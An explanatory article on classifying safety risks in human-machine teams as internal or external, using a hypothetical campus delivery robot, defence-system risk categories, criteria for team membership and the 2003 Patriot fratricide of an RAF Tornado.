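# Internal and External Safety Risks in Human-Machine Teams

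## What is a human-machine team, and what is a safety risk in one?

A human-machine team is a group of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. A warehouse worker and the robot that brings her shelves can form one, and so can a pilot and the software that flies much of the aircraft. When such a team fails, it can hurt people in the team, such as a worker struck by a robot arm, or people outside it, such as a pedestrian hit by an automated car. Safety risks are classed as internal or external according to whether the person at risk belongs to the team.

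### People and machines that depend on each other

Recent definitions of a human-machine team broadly agree. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, May 2025), a NASA paper on electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, defines a team as human and machine agents who work interdependently toward a collective goal. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) defines teams of people and AI systems in nearly the same way.

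The key word is "interdependently". For Neogi and colleagues, this means a team member may need someone else's task done before she can do her own, or may have a stake in how the whole job turns out. Hughes and Habli use a finer scale from the psychology of human teams. Interdependence is pooled when each member contributes without interacting with the others, sequential when one must act before the next can, reciprocal when two members go back and forth, and intensive when everyone works together as a unit. They found no pooled case among the 54 experiments they examined, which makes sense because a person and a machine that never interact hardly look like a team.

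The idea of a shared goal is less precise. Hughes and Habli ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI system, and whether the goal belongs to the task or to the team. For safety purposes, it is enough that designers built the machine to pursue an outcome that the people are also working toward, even if the machine doesn't want anything.

The remaining element is autonomy, which Neogi and colleagues describe as freedom to act and decide independently of others, together with the ability to scan and analyse the surroundings, make decisions that fit an assigned goal and learn from what happens. They add that a true teammate would need more autonomy than systems had at the time. Read strictly, this would mean that aviation had no human-machine teams. A longer definition, which Hughes and Habli quote from a 2023 review by Berretta and colleagues, includes machines that are only partially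 autonomous.

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes autonomy from automation. Automation does a narrow job that a designer has programmed in advance, while an autonomous machine can respond to situations nobody designed it for and has some authority to direct its own actions. The paper gives the example of a pilot who sets an autopilot's heading and altitude without worry but would balk at an autonomous drone replacing her wingman on a dangerous mission. Her life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot's behaviour is easy to verify, whereas she has to believe that the drone will protect her when she needs it.

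This is a thought experiment, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends on who is judging, since both kinds of machine run on algorithms. The difference still matters in practice, because an engineer can list everything a simple autopilot will do and check each item, but can't make a complete list for a machine that has to cope with situations its designers never foresaw.

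### Tool, teammate or supervised machine

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the debate over whether a machine can be a teammate to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague to cooperate with, while Douglas Engelbart imagined it as an extension of its user. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman takes Engelbart's side today and rejects the term "teammate" in favour of "supertool".

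Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, describe the question as still open. They also report critics' objection that the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems and give machines credit that people have earned. Presumably it could also shift blame from people to machines. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which deals with military systems, looks for a middle position between agent and tool by comparing the person and the AI system to a handler and a dog. AI systems are not agents, or not yet, but they are opaque and unpredictable enough that using one like a hammer would be risky. The handler gives the orders and is responsible for what the pair does.

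A stricter definition of "team" would exclude many studies of human-AI teams. Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the team members worked together. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, an AI system recommended an answer and a person then decided. The person could have done the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how such a system is more than a tool. Requiring that people perceive the AI system as a teammate and that it have abilities of its own would exclude 25 of the experiments (46%). This figure is rough because one author did the sorting and the sample includes only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords.

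Another reason to be careful with this literature is that the research that defines human-AI teams has mostly been on teams in which nobody could get hurt. Twenty-nine of the studies used an experimental or simulated set-up and 17 used a commercial game. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) finds much the same in earlier work on AI teammates, which relied on chatbots with a single user, video-game bots, or a hidden human playing the AI.

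It is harder to decide whether supervision counts as teamwork than whether tool use does. Lyons and colleagues treat supervision as the role left to the human under automation, when the machine does the job and the person watches. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, instead count supervisory control, in which people oversee and intervene, as one way for a human-robot team to collaborate. They drew 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, keeping only those that supported coordinated roles, shared responsibility or distributed decisions toward a common objective. Two researchers did the first reading independently and agreed 87% of the time. One of their main disagreements was over where teamwork ends and ordinary human-robot interaction begins.

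On a stricter view, making a machine a team member would change how people supervise it. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) considers plant operators and technicians who are used to mastering their equipment. If an AI system joined them as a teammate, they would oversee it through critical discussion with it and negotiate which tasks it could take over. Few machines that move around among people work with them in this way.

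A human-machine team can be defined by interdependence. A guard who watches an automatic gate on a monitor supervises it, but the two are not a team, because the gate opens and closes the same way whether or not he is there. A machine that stops at an obstacle and waits for a person's permission to continue does form a team with that person. The machine depends on the person for permission, and the person depends on the machine to stop at the right moment. They are a team even though the person gives all the orders. Choudhuri and colleagues cite three requirements for such joint work from Johnson and colleagues: people must be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

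Neogi and colleagues identify a weakness in such arrangements, the authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to carry out an activity while another is responsible for the result. The responsible agent has to monitor the activity in addition to its other tasks. US airworthiness rules, as Neogi and colleagues read them, assume that the aircraft is a tool of the pilots who are responsible for it, so the rules were not written for designs that divide the work differently.

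For questions of safety, it is more useful to define "team" broadly, as any people and machines that depend on each other for a shared goal, provided the machines have some autonomy. A robot that knocks someone over does the same damage whether or not its designers call it a teammate, and a narrower definition would exclude supervised machines and the injuries they cause.

### Harm, hazard and risk

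Safety engineering has a more settled vocabulary. Its common reference is ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), written by two international standards bodies for the committees that write safety standards.

The Guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A scalded hand is a harm, and the boiling water in a kettle is a hazard. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The same boiling water poses a low risk when the kettle stands at the back of the counter and a much higher risk when its cord hangs within a toddler's reach.

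People often don't distinguish hazard from risk in everyday speech. IEC (2013) notes in its technical vocabulary that the French word *risque* can mean either.

The Guide splits the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the kettle example, these are how often the child is in the kitchen while the water is hot, how likely she is to pull the cord, and whether an adult is close enough to catch the kettle. A parent can lower the risk by changing any of these.

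How to combine probability with severity is left open in the Guide's definition. Engineers often multiply the two:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

The formula is convenient, but using it involves a judgement that a one-in-a-million chance of a death is equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that someone has rated a thousand times less severe. Many people would not regard those as the same.

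Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and on the current values of society. A safe product therefore still carries some risk. ISO/IEC recommend writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that nobody takes the word "safety" as a guarantee of protection from all hazards. They also observe that risk is often easier to control at work than in public places or at home, because an employer can train people, set procedures and require protective equipment.

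### Accidents and attacks

None of these definitions covers intent, which engineers address by distinguishing safety from security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), proposes separate Chinese terms for the two because engineers writing in Chinese have long used *anquan* for both. In Zhao's account, safety deals with harm from failures, design defects, performance limits, environmental disturbances or human error, while security deals with attackers, unauthorised access and deliberate abuse.

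Zhao also gives a shorthand from Bloomfield and Rushby, two researchers on critical systems, that safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. Zhao warns that this is not a complete definition. In a human-machine team, for example, a worker struck by the robot she works with may well count as part of the system, but her injury is still a safety matter.

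Attacks can cause accidents. Zhao's examples include a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes and one that makes a medical device give the wrong dose. In a third, the developers of an automated vehicle argue that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker then installs a software update that changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception system, which invalidates their argument. Safety features can also make attacks easier, since a remote diagnostic link or an emergency maintenance password gives an intruder a way in.

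### A delivery robot on a campus

In a hypothetical example, a university runs a few knee-high robots that carry meals along its footpaths. A worker loads each robot at the kitchen door. The robot drives itself, steering around people and stopping at kerbs. When its software can't find a way forward, it halts and sends a request to a supervisor in another building, who watches several robots on a screen and can stop or steer any of them. The recipient meets the robot outside a residence hall, unlocks the lid with a phone and takes out the food. Passers-by share the path the whole way, and most ignore the robot.

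The worker, the supervisor and the robot depend on each other in ways that fit the definitions. The robot cannot leave until the worker has loaded it, which is sequential interdependence, and the supervisor and the robot exchange requests and commands, which is reciprocal interdependence. Whether the recipient is a team member is less obvious and depends on the criteria for membership.

Neogi and colleagues report a study of a similar set-up with small drones instead of ground robots. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of cookie deliveries in which remote operators could not see the drones. Five electric drones flew 30 missions, or 60 flights, and the researchers gave one a degraded battery. If nobody noticed, that drone would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when the monitoring took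 place. No version detected the fault perfectly, and monitoring added to the workload. The operators were part of a computer model, so the result is weak evidence of how often real supervisors would miss such a fault, but it does show that poor timing or missing information can be enough to hide one.

On the campus, a loaded robot may roll over the worker's foot, or its lid may close on the recipient's fingers. It may knock down a passer-by who steps out from behind a hedge, or block a ramp and force a wheelchair user to go around it through traffic. The supervisor may be busy with another robot when the warning comes, and a car may run over the robot.

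Deliberate acts can also cause harm. Taking over the robot's steering through the network is an attack, which is a security matter. A student who sits on the robot for a photograph is misusing it, but under Guide 51, designers should allow for misuse that is easy to predict, so a resulting injury would still be a safety matter.

The robot's moving weight is the same hazard for everyone near it, but the risk differs from person to person. The worker stands beside robots for hours a day, so her exposure is high, but she is trained and knows which way they roll. A passer-by is close to one for only a few seconds, but has had no training and may be looking at a phone.

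## What does the division into internal and external risks say?

*Safety Issues in Human-Machine Collaboration and Possible Countermeasures* (Ma and Wang, 2022) divides the safety problems of human-machine teams into two groups. Internal issues lie within the human-machine system, and external issues lie outside it, up to the level of organisations and whole societies. Ma and Wang, industrial engineers at Tsinghua University, start from the observation that people, machines and their interactions are all imperfect. They then list countermeasures from earlier literature, which they hope will help people control autonomous machines and the teams that include them.

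In a review from the same year, *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making*, Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2022) use "machine" to mean an intelligent system that can make decisions partly or fully on its own. This covers both the delivery robot and a program that recommends a medical treatment but never touches anyone. They describe a risky choice by the likelihood and consequences of each outcome, much as Guide 51 does for harm. Their examples include choosing a treatment and allocating medical resources in a pandemic, so a team can do harm through a bad decision as well as through a collision.

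Ma and Wang define both groups of issues in one sentence of their abstract, but the word "issue" is ambiguous. An issue within the system could be a fault that starts there, an injury that happens there, or a problem that people there have to solve. If every problem comes from imperfect people, imperfect machines or their interaction, then every cause is inside the team, and "external" must describe where the effects occur. But an organisation can also be a cause, for example when a university sets delivery times that its loaders can meet only by rushing.

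### Cause, victim and remedy

Suppose an intruder breaks into the campus network, takes over a delivery robot's steering and drives it into the worker loading it, breaking her ankle. Whether this counts as an internal or external risk depends on what those words describe.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out a vocabulary for the causes of computer failures. It draws a boundary between a system and its environment, which is everything the system interacts with. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error in the system's state, and an error can lead to a failure, in which the system no longer does what it should. A fault is internal if it originates inside the boundary and external if it originates outside.

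By this definition, the attack on the robot is an external fault. It would be one even if the intruder worked for the university, because Avižienis and colleagues also count operators and administrators who exceed their rights as intruders. However, an external fault normally needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it do damage. On the campus, this might be a steering link whose factory password nobody changed. Avižienis and colleagues compare such an attack to physical interference with hardware that lacks shielding. The broken ankle therefore has one cause outside the system and another inside it, and anyone who sorts risks by cause has to decide which one counts.

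Whether a fault is internal or external also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the robot alone, a supervisor who steers it into the worker by mistake introduces an external fault, as the intruder did, but if the system is the whole team, the supervisor's mistake is internal. Avižienis and colleagues mainly have computers in mind and place the people who use and maintain a computer in its environment, but they allow for the wider boundary because they intend their definitions to be relevant to systems that include people and organisations.

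Sorting risks by victim gives a simpler answer. The worker belongs to the team, so the risk to her is internal no matter who controlled the robot. If the intruder had driven the robot into a passer-by, the risk would have been external, even with the same attack and the same password. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) also sorts dangers by whether they threaten the user, the environment or the machine.

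Research on software assistants has also begun to consider people other than the user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of 58 studies, identifies 118 instances of risk that arise when an assistant designed around one person involves others. The original studies supported 94 of these with evidence such as experiments or interviews, and the other 24 with argument or illustrative examples. The total depends on what researchers chose to study, so it doesn't measure how often other people are harmed. The review also distinguishes people who are directly involved from those who are indirectly involved, which is a finer division than inside and outside.

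European law on dangerous substances uses "internal" and "external" to describe emergency measures. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the operator of an "upper-tier" site, which holds especially large quantities of such substances, writes an internal emergency plan for measures inside the site. The operator also gives the public authorities the information they need to write an external emergency plan for measures outside the site, and they then have two years to write it. A single explosion could trigger both plans. The division determines who prepares for what without requiring anyone to agree on the cause first.

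In the robot case, the remedies are both internal and external. The supervisor can stop the robot and a university technician can close the steering link, while an ambulance crew treats the worker and the police look for the intruder. The external help depends partly on internal help, because the police will probably need the university's network records to trace the attack. The broken ankle is therefore external by cause (if the attack matters more than the password), internal by victim, and both by remedy.

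### A three-way division for defence systems

In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) use "external" for a source of danger. They are engineers in Braunschweig who apply ideas from automated driving to defence systems. Their main example is ground-based air defence, which fires missiles at attacking aircraft and other airborne targets. Such a system often stands among the civilians it protects, and falling debris may hurt someone even when the system works as intended.

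Braun and colleagues divide the risks into three categories, and compare what happens with and without the system:

| Category of risk | With the air defence system | Without it in action |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm by the system | Debris or an accidental launch may hurt civilians or damage property | Accidents in transport, storage or maintenance may still happen |
| Intended harm by the system | The missile destroys the attacking target | None |
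| Harm from an external threat | The threat may shrink, but the system can become a target and affect escalation | The airborne threat remains |

The external threat justifies the other risks. Without it, as Braun and colleagues point out, there is little or no reason to introduce a system that can harm people by accident and is meant to destroy things. The external threat is also the hardest risk to calculate, because it depends on what an attacker will do.

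Their division does not separate risks by who is harmed. Unintended harm includes harm to the soldiers and workers who handle the system and to the civilians under the debris, although the soldiers are part of the team and the civilians are not. The scheme would hardly divide the risks on the campus, because nobody intends the delivery robots to hurt people or to ward off an attack. An ordinary accident would count as unintended harm whether it injured the loader or a passer-by.

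The intruder's attack wouldn't clearly fit either category. Braun and colleagues treat cyberattacks separately from external threats because countering cyberattacks isn't the purpose of an air defence system. They also argue that the risk from a cyberattack can't be attributed to the system under attack, although its developers still have to protect against it. Identifying the cause of a risk therefore isn't enough to determine who has to reduce it.

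The categories rest on a distinction between the cause of a risk and its context. When automated cars are introduced, existing traffic is the context and the cars are a new cause of risk, so their developers have to keep that risk tolerable. The distinction is harder to apply when there is an attacker. One could call the attacker the cause of the falling debris, since without an attack there would be no missile and no debris. But one could also treat the attacker as part of the context and the defence system as the cause, since the system's designers have some control over the danger from debris.

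Braun and colleagues accept that the choice depends on who is judging and can become a political argument. They add that it requires a clear system boundary, which is hard to draw when a defence system has many connected parts. Sorting by victim also needs a boundary, but only to settle who belongs to the team, and it doesn't require picking one cause from a chain of events.

### Why sort by victim?

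For human-machine teams, it is most useful to divide risks by who or what is harmed. From here on, a risk is internal if it harms the team's own people or equipment, and external if it harms people, organisations or a society outside the team.

One advantage is that every harm then counts once. The total risk from the campus robots is the sum over all the harms they might do:

total risk = sum of (probability of each harm × its severity)

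Sorting by victim splits this sum into two parts that don't overlap:

total risk = internal risk + external risk

A collision that injures both the worker and a passer-by causes two harms, one internal and one external. Sorting harms by cause would be messier, because the worker's broken ankle has both an external cause, the attack, and an internal one, the password. An analyst would have to count the ankle twice or choose one category. Adding internal and external risks still assumes that people can rate all harms on one scale of severity, and that everyone is clearly inside or outside the team.

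Keeping the two parts separate also shows who bears the risk. Braun and colleagues warn of a "risk subsidy", a term Koopman and Widen use in writing about automated vehicles, where a system reduces risk overall but still behaves unacceptably under particular conditions. Someone who looks only at the total risk may miss this. A subsidy can also shift risk unfairly from one group to another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campus robots injure ten loaders and two passers-by a year. The university programs the robots to pull away from the kitchen door faster, so that loaders spend less time near them. Injuries to loaders fall to four, but injuries to passers-by rise to five. Injuries to passers-by have more than doubled, but someone looking only at the total would see an improvement, from twelve to nine.

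Braun and colleagues deny that their balancing of risks amounts to a subsidy, because they weigh the benefit and the collateral damage within the same scenario. This avoids averaging over unrelated situations but doesn't fully solve the problem of fairness, since the people endangered by the debris may not be the people the missile saved. They themselves note that the groups at risk from a defence system may differ from the people who make the decisions about it.

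Team members usually have more control over their risk than outsiders, because their employer can train and equip them. A passer-by may not know that the university has changed the robots' software. Xiong and colleagues cite research on public decisions, in which someone other than the decision-maker bears the consequences, and report that such decisions provoke strong emotions and moral dilemmas. That research was not about robots, but the university is in a similar position when it sets the robots' speed on a public path.

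The main drawback is that an engineer can't work out what to repair from the victim's identity. After the break-in, the technician has to find the weak password whether the robot hit a loader or a student. An accident record therefore needs an entry for the cause as well as one for the victim.

### What two categories leave out

A bruised toe and a death are both internal if they happen to the loader, so the university also needs to know how severe and how probable each harm is to decide which risk to deal with first. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by comparing the harm with the benefit of the service when it works. The harm is similar in size to the benefit in a minor failure, such as a meal arriving cold, and orders of magnitude greater in a catastrophic one. Engineers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity.

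Severity can also affect how a team should divide its work. Xiong and colleagues describe a proposal by Saenz and colleagues to base the division on how severe the risks are and how well defined the problem is. When the problem is fairly well defined but the risks are severe, the machine does the task and people monitor it. When the risks are low and the problem is open-ended, people and machines interact repeatedly and learn from each other. Knowing that a risk is internal would not help a designer choose between these arrangements.

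The division also leaves out intent. An intruder may want to hurt the loader, while a supervisor may skip a safety procedure to get a late delivery moving. Avižienis and colleagues would call the supervisor's act deliberate but not malicious, because the supervisor chose to break the rule without realising what damage it could do. They also separate accidents from mistakes by people who aren't competent to do the job. If the loader gets hurt, the risk is internal in every case, but the university would respond very differently to a saboteur than to an untrained supervisor.

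Intent and competence are two of eight properties that Avižienis and colleagues use to classify faults. The others include whether a fault is in hardware or software, whether people or nature caused it, and whether it arises during development or use. Each property has two values, which gives 256 possible combinations, but many make no sense. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray can't involve intent. They identify 31 likely combinations. All eight properties describe causes, and dividing risks by victim leaves out all of them.

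Timing matters because a fault can lie dormant, as when a programmer's mistake does nothing for a year, until a robot meets the one kind of kerb that triggers it. The risks people will tolerate can also change over time. Braun and colleagues suspect that society would barely tolerate the risk of an accidental missile launch in peacetime but might judge it differently under threat of attack. Defence systems can take decades to develop, so their designers may have to guess which situation they are designing for.

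Other classifications fill some of these gaps. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, groups recurring problems in human-AI collaboration into six clusters. An analyst can use these classifications alongside the division into internal and external risks, since a problem such as misplaced trust in a machine can lead to injury of a team member or someone outside the team.

The division remains useful because it is easy to forget one side. An engineer who treats the whole team as the system, and relies on the shorthand about harm to the environment that Zhao warns is incomplete, would leave out the loader's injuries. A designer who thinks only about the people using the robot will probably remember the loader's foot and the recipient's fingers, but may never think of the wheelchair user who finds the ramp blocked.

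## Who counts as inside the team and who as outside?

Sorting risks by victim requires deciding who belongs to the team. The loader clearly does and the wheelchair user at the blocked ramp clearly doesn't, but the student who unlocks the robot's lid and takes out her lunch is harder to place. There are at least five possible criteria: where a person is, what role she has in the task, whether she can control or stop the machine, whether she accepts the risk and benefits from it, and whether she works for the organisation that runs the machine. Most of the scholars behind these criteria were writing about safety in general, not team membership, so applying them to the campus robots takes some interpretation.

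### Perrow's four groups of victims

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984), a sociologist's study of why complex technologies fail, sorts victims into four groups. First-party victims are the operators. Second-party victims are other staff and the system's users, such as passengers on a ship. Third-party victims are innocent bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. Perrow observes that the number of people at risk generally rises steeply from operators to future generations, while the pay for taking the risk falls and the risk becomes less well known.

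On the campus, the loader and the supervisor are operators, the recipient is a user and the passer-by is a bystander. The robots pose little danger to future generations.

Perrow used the groups to argue about which technologies a society should accept. He wrote that most work on safety deals with operators and to some extent with users, whereas he was concerned with bystanders and future generations. He left operators out when he compared how catastrophic different technologies could be. For users, he counted more than 100 deaths as a catastrophe, and added that a threshold of 200 would not have changed his analysis. He wanted to abandon nuclear power partly because accidents are inevitable in such complex systems and partly because of who the victims would be.

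A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* criticizes Perrow for counting only the victims of accidents, which excludes people harmed by ordinary pollution. Similarly, if the campus robots regularly force a wheelchair user into the road but no car ever hits her, a list of accident victims won't include her.

Perrow's four groups are hard to reduce to two categories because one of them combines staff and users. For example, neither a clerk in a shipping company's cabin office nor a passenger on the same ship steers it, but they have little else in common. The five criteria give different answers mostly for people like these.

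### Place and role

The simplest criterion is location. A person is inside the team if she is in the machine or its work area. The European directive on dangerous substances makes a similar distinction between emergency plans for inside a site and those for outside it. The line is easy to draw around a factory. When gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, the workers were inside the plant and the nearby residents, thousands of whom died, were outside.

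Physical location is a poor test of who belongs to the team. The campus robots work on a public footpath with no fence, so this test would count a passer-by as inside the team and the supervisor, who sits in another building, as outside it. In the classification that Hughes and Habli apply to human-AI teams, members may be close enough to talk face to face, far enough apart that they communicate mostly through computers, or a mixture of the two. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise counts people as operators if they monitor a machine "however distantly". Location is still worth recording because it determines whom the robot can hit.

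Classifying people by role follows more directly from the definition of a team. A person is inside if the others depend on her to do part of the joint task. The loader and the supervisor are both clearly inside.

It is less clear whether the recipient is on the team. One of the seven kinds of work Hughes and Habli describe is human service, which means providing a good or service to another party, such as a customer. By that description, the recipient is the other party, not a team member. But the robot can't finish the delivery until she unlocks the lid, which looks like sequential interdependence. Someone who signs for a parcel also completes a delivery, though, and few people would say she is on the courier's team.

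Researchers usually think of teams as deliberately formed groups that last for more than one interaction, which also counts against including the recipient in the team. But Hughes and Habli allow for ad hoc teams that assemble for a single event and then disband, so this doesn't settle the question.

Classifying people by role can give strange results for managers. Hughes and Habli note that an external manager may lead a team without belonging to it. Suppose a catering manager sets the robots' delivery times from an office and never deals with individual deliveries. If a robot ran over his foot, the injury would be external by role, even though he had more influence over the robots' work than the loader did.

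### Power to control or stop the machine

Control is the usual criterion in engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, defines a system as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. The analyst chooses the system's boundary, and Leveson and Thomas find it most useful to include the parts that the designers have some control over, because engineers can only remove hazards they can influence. The designers of a nuclear power plant can't control the wind and may not be able to choose how close the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.

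On the campus, the designers can control how fast the robot approaches a student but not whether she looks up from her phone, so by this rule the robot's speed is inside the boundary and her attention is outside it.

The rule helps engineers decide what to redesign, but they should not use it to decide whose injuries matter. Leveson and Thomas count as a loss anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, including things beyond the designers' control. Their sample list of losses has separate entries for damage to a vehicle and damage to objects outside it, but only one entry for death or injury, which covers everybody. So even if the student is outside the boundary, her broken wrist is still a loss that the designers should prevent. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, adopts the same rule but calls the boundary "an arbitrary construct" that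 may only mark a division of responsibility.

One way to test membership by control is to ask whether a person can steer or stop the machine during the task. The supervisor can do both. The loader has less control, because she can keep a robot at the kitchen door by not loading it but can't steer it once it has left.

The passer-by can also stop the robot by standing in front of it, but only if the robot detects her, and a failure to detect her may be what causes a collision. A person who depends on the machine's own sensors to stop it has no useful control over it.

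Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the engineers' rule but points out that developers typically don't control all the conditions that lead to an accident. Someone therefore also has to examine the institutions around the machine and assign responsibilities to them. For software that predicts crime, Dobbe would extend the boundary to include where the data comes from and how police officers use the predictions.

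Dobbe gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a system that classified people by risk wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers' model should have included what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health. If one treats the officials and their software as a team, the families were outside it by role, control and employment. An analysis limited to what the software's designers controlled could have missed the families, even though they faced the greatest harm.

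### Consent, benefit and employment

The recipient and the passer-by may stand equally close to the robot, but only the recipient asked it to come. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a way to describe this difference. The analyst first identifies everyone concerned and asks who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it, and who makes decisions about it. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. Finally, the analyst weighs the risks and benefits for each individual and considers how they are distributed.

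One person can have several of these roles. The recipient has all three in a small way, because she chooses to order, gets lunch and may pinch her fingers in the lid. The loader is exposed and earns a wage, but her main decision was to take the job. The supervisor earns a wage and makes decisions about the robots but has almost no exposure to them. University managers also decide and benefit, and they are seldom near a robot. The passer-by may be exposed without benefiting or having any say, and that combination is likely to be a problem.

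A person would count as inside the team if she knowingly accepts the risk and gets something in return. This criterion would explain why a passenger's death in a car crash seems different from a pedestrian's. But consent comes in degrees. A loader who needs the wage may accept a risk she would rather refuse, and a hungry student probably doesn't think about the lid when she orders. If the university hid a fault from the loader, she wouldn't have knowingly accepted the risk from it, so by this criterion she would be outside the team just when she most needed its protection.

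Benefit is also hard to define. A person who walks past the robot today may have ordered lunch from it yesterday. If occasional benefits count, most students on the campus are partly inside the team.

Employment is easier to check, because the university has payroll records and contracts. It also roughly identifies the people who are paid and trained to deal with the risk.

A worker's contract can change without changing the danger they face. If the university hires a catering company to load the robots, the loader may do the same job at the same door for a new employer. The university could then report fewer injuries among its employees without having made anyone safer.

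Counting contractors as insiders solves this problem, but only contracts to do work should qualify. Otherwise the recipient would be an insider because she bought a meal, and a ship's passenger would be one because he bought a ticket. A rule based on employment would still exclude an unpaid volunteer who loads robots during a staff shortage, although she does the same work as the loader.

### Seven people under five criteria

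Three more people help to show where the criteria conflict: a passenger in a driverless taxi, a patient under anaesthetic while a surgeon operates on her with a robot, and a contractor who repairs the delivery robots. The entries below are judgements, and some depend on details such as whether the taxi has a stop button.

| Person | Place | Role in the task | Control | Consent and benefit | Employment or contract to work |
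|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | In | In | Partly in | In | In |
| Remote supervisor | Out | In | In | In, with little risk to accept | In |
| Recipient | In, briefly | Unclear | Out | In | Out |
| Passer-by | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Taxi passenger | In | Out | Unclear | In | Out |
| Surgical patient | In | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Maintenance contractor | In, at times | Unclear | In during repairs | In | In |

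The campus cases would be fairly easy to classify if place were not a criterion. Place is the only criterion that puts the supervisor outside the team and the passer-by inside it. The loader is inside by every criterion except control, by which she is partly inside.

The recipient, the taxi passenger and the surgical patient are borderline cases. They count as inside the team if the criterion is location or consent, but outside if it is employment. All three are also users and belong to the group in which Perrow places passengers and non-operating staff.

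A surgical patient can meet some criteria for being inside the team but not others. She made the most important decision when she agreed to the operation, but she handed her control to the surgeon, and during the operation she can't stop the robot or notice that something is wrong. A passenger in a driverless taxi keeps a little control through the stop button, though a small child in the back seat may not be able to reach it.

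The contractor is hard to classify because his role changes over time. While a robot is open on his workbench, he can cut its power, and the team depends on him to get it running again. If the same robot hits him as he walks across the campus on his day off, he is a passer-by. Hughes and Habli treat their description of a team as valid for a specific moment, because a team's structure and membership can change. Whether a person counts as inside or outside the team should likewise depend on what they were doing when the harm occurred.

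Role is the best general criterion, because a team consists of people and machines that depend on each other. It places the loader and the supervisor inside the team and the passer-by outside, regardless of who employs them. Used alone, though, it puts the patient in the same category as a visitor whom the surgical robot hits in the corridor, even though only the patient accepted a risk in the hope of getting better.

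It is therefore safer to count boundary cases separately. In the invented figures for the faster campus robots, four loaders and five passers-by were injured in a year. Suppose that six recipients also caught their fingers in the lid. If recipients are inside the team, there were ten internal injuries and five external ones. If they are outside, there were four internal injuries and eleven external ones. The university could truthfully say either that two-thirds of the injuries were internal or that nearly three-quarters were external. A separate count avoids this:

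total risk = internal risk + risk to boundary cases + external risk

The university can then decide what it owes to recipients without first settling whether they belong to the team.

### Nested boundaries and the Patriot shootdowns

A person can also be outside a small team and inside a larger one. Leveson and Thomas note that a system can contain subsystems and be part of a larger system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing the crews. The crews were outside the teams operating the batteries but inside the larger force that both belonged to.

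A Patriot battery is a human-machine team whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky while a crew monitors the results. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of a British aircraft on the night of 22–23 March 2003. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but it received no answer.

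The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules for self-defence and fired, and the missile instantly killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The inquiry found several contributing causes. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery's software used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, because they covered weapons from all over the world rather than just those that Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

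Other causes came from outside both crews. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft hadn't considered where the Patriot batteries were. One headquarters in Kuwait commanded the US Army's air defence units, while another in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace.

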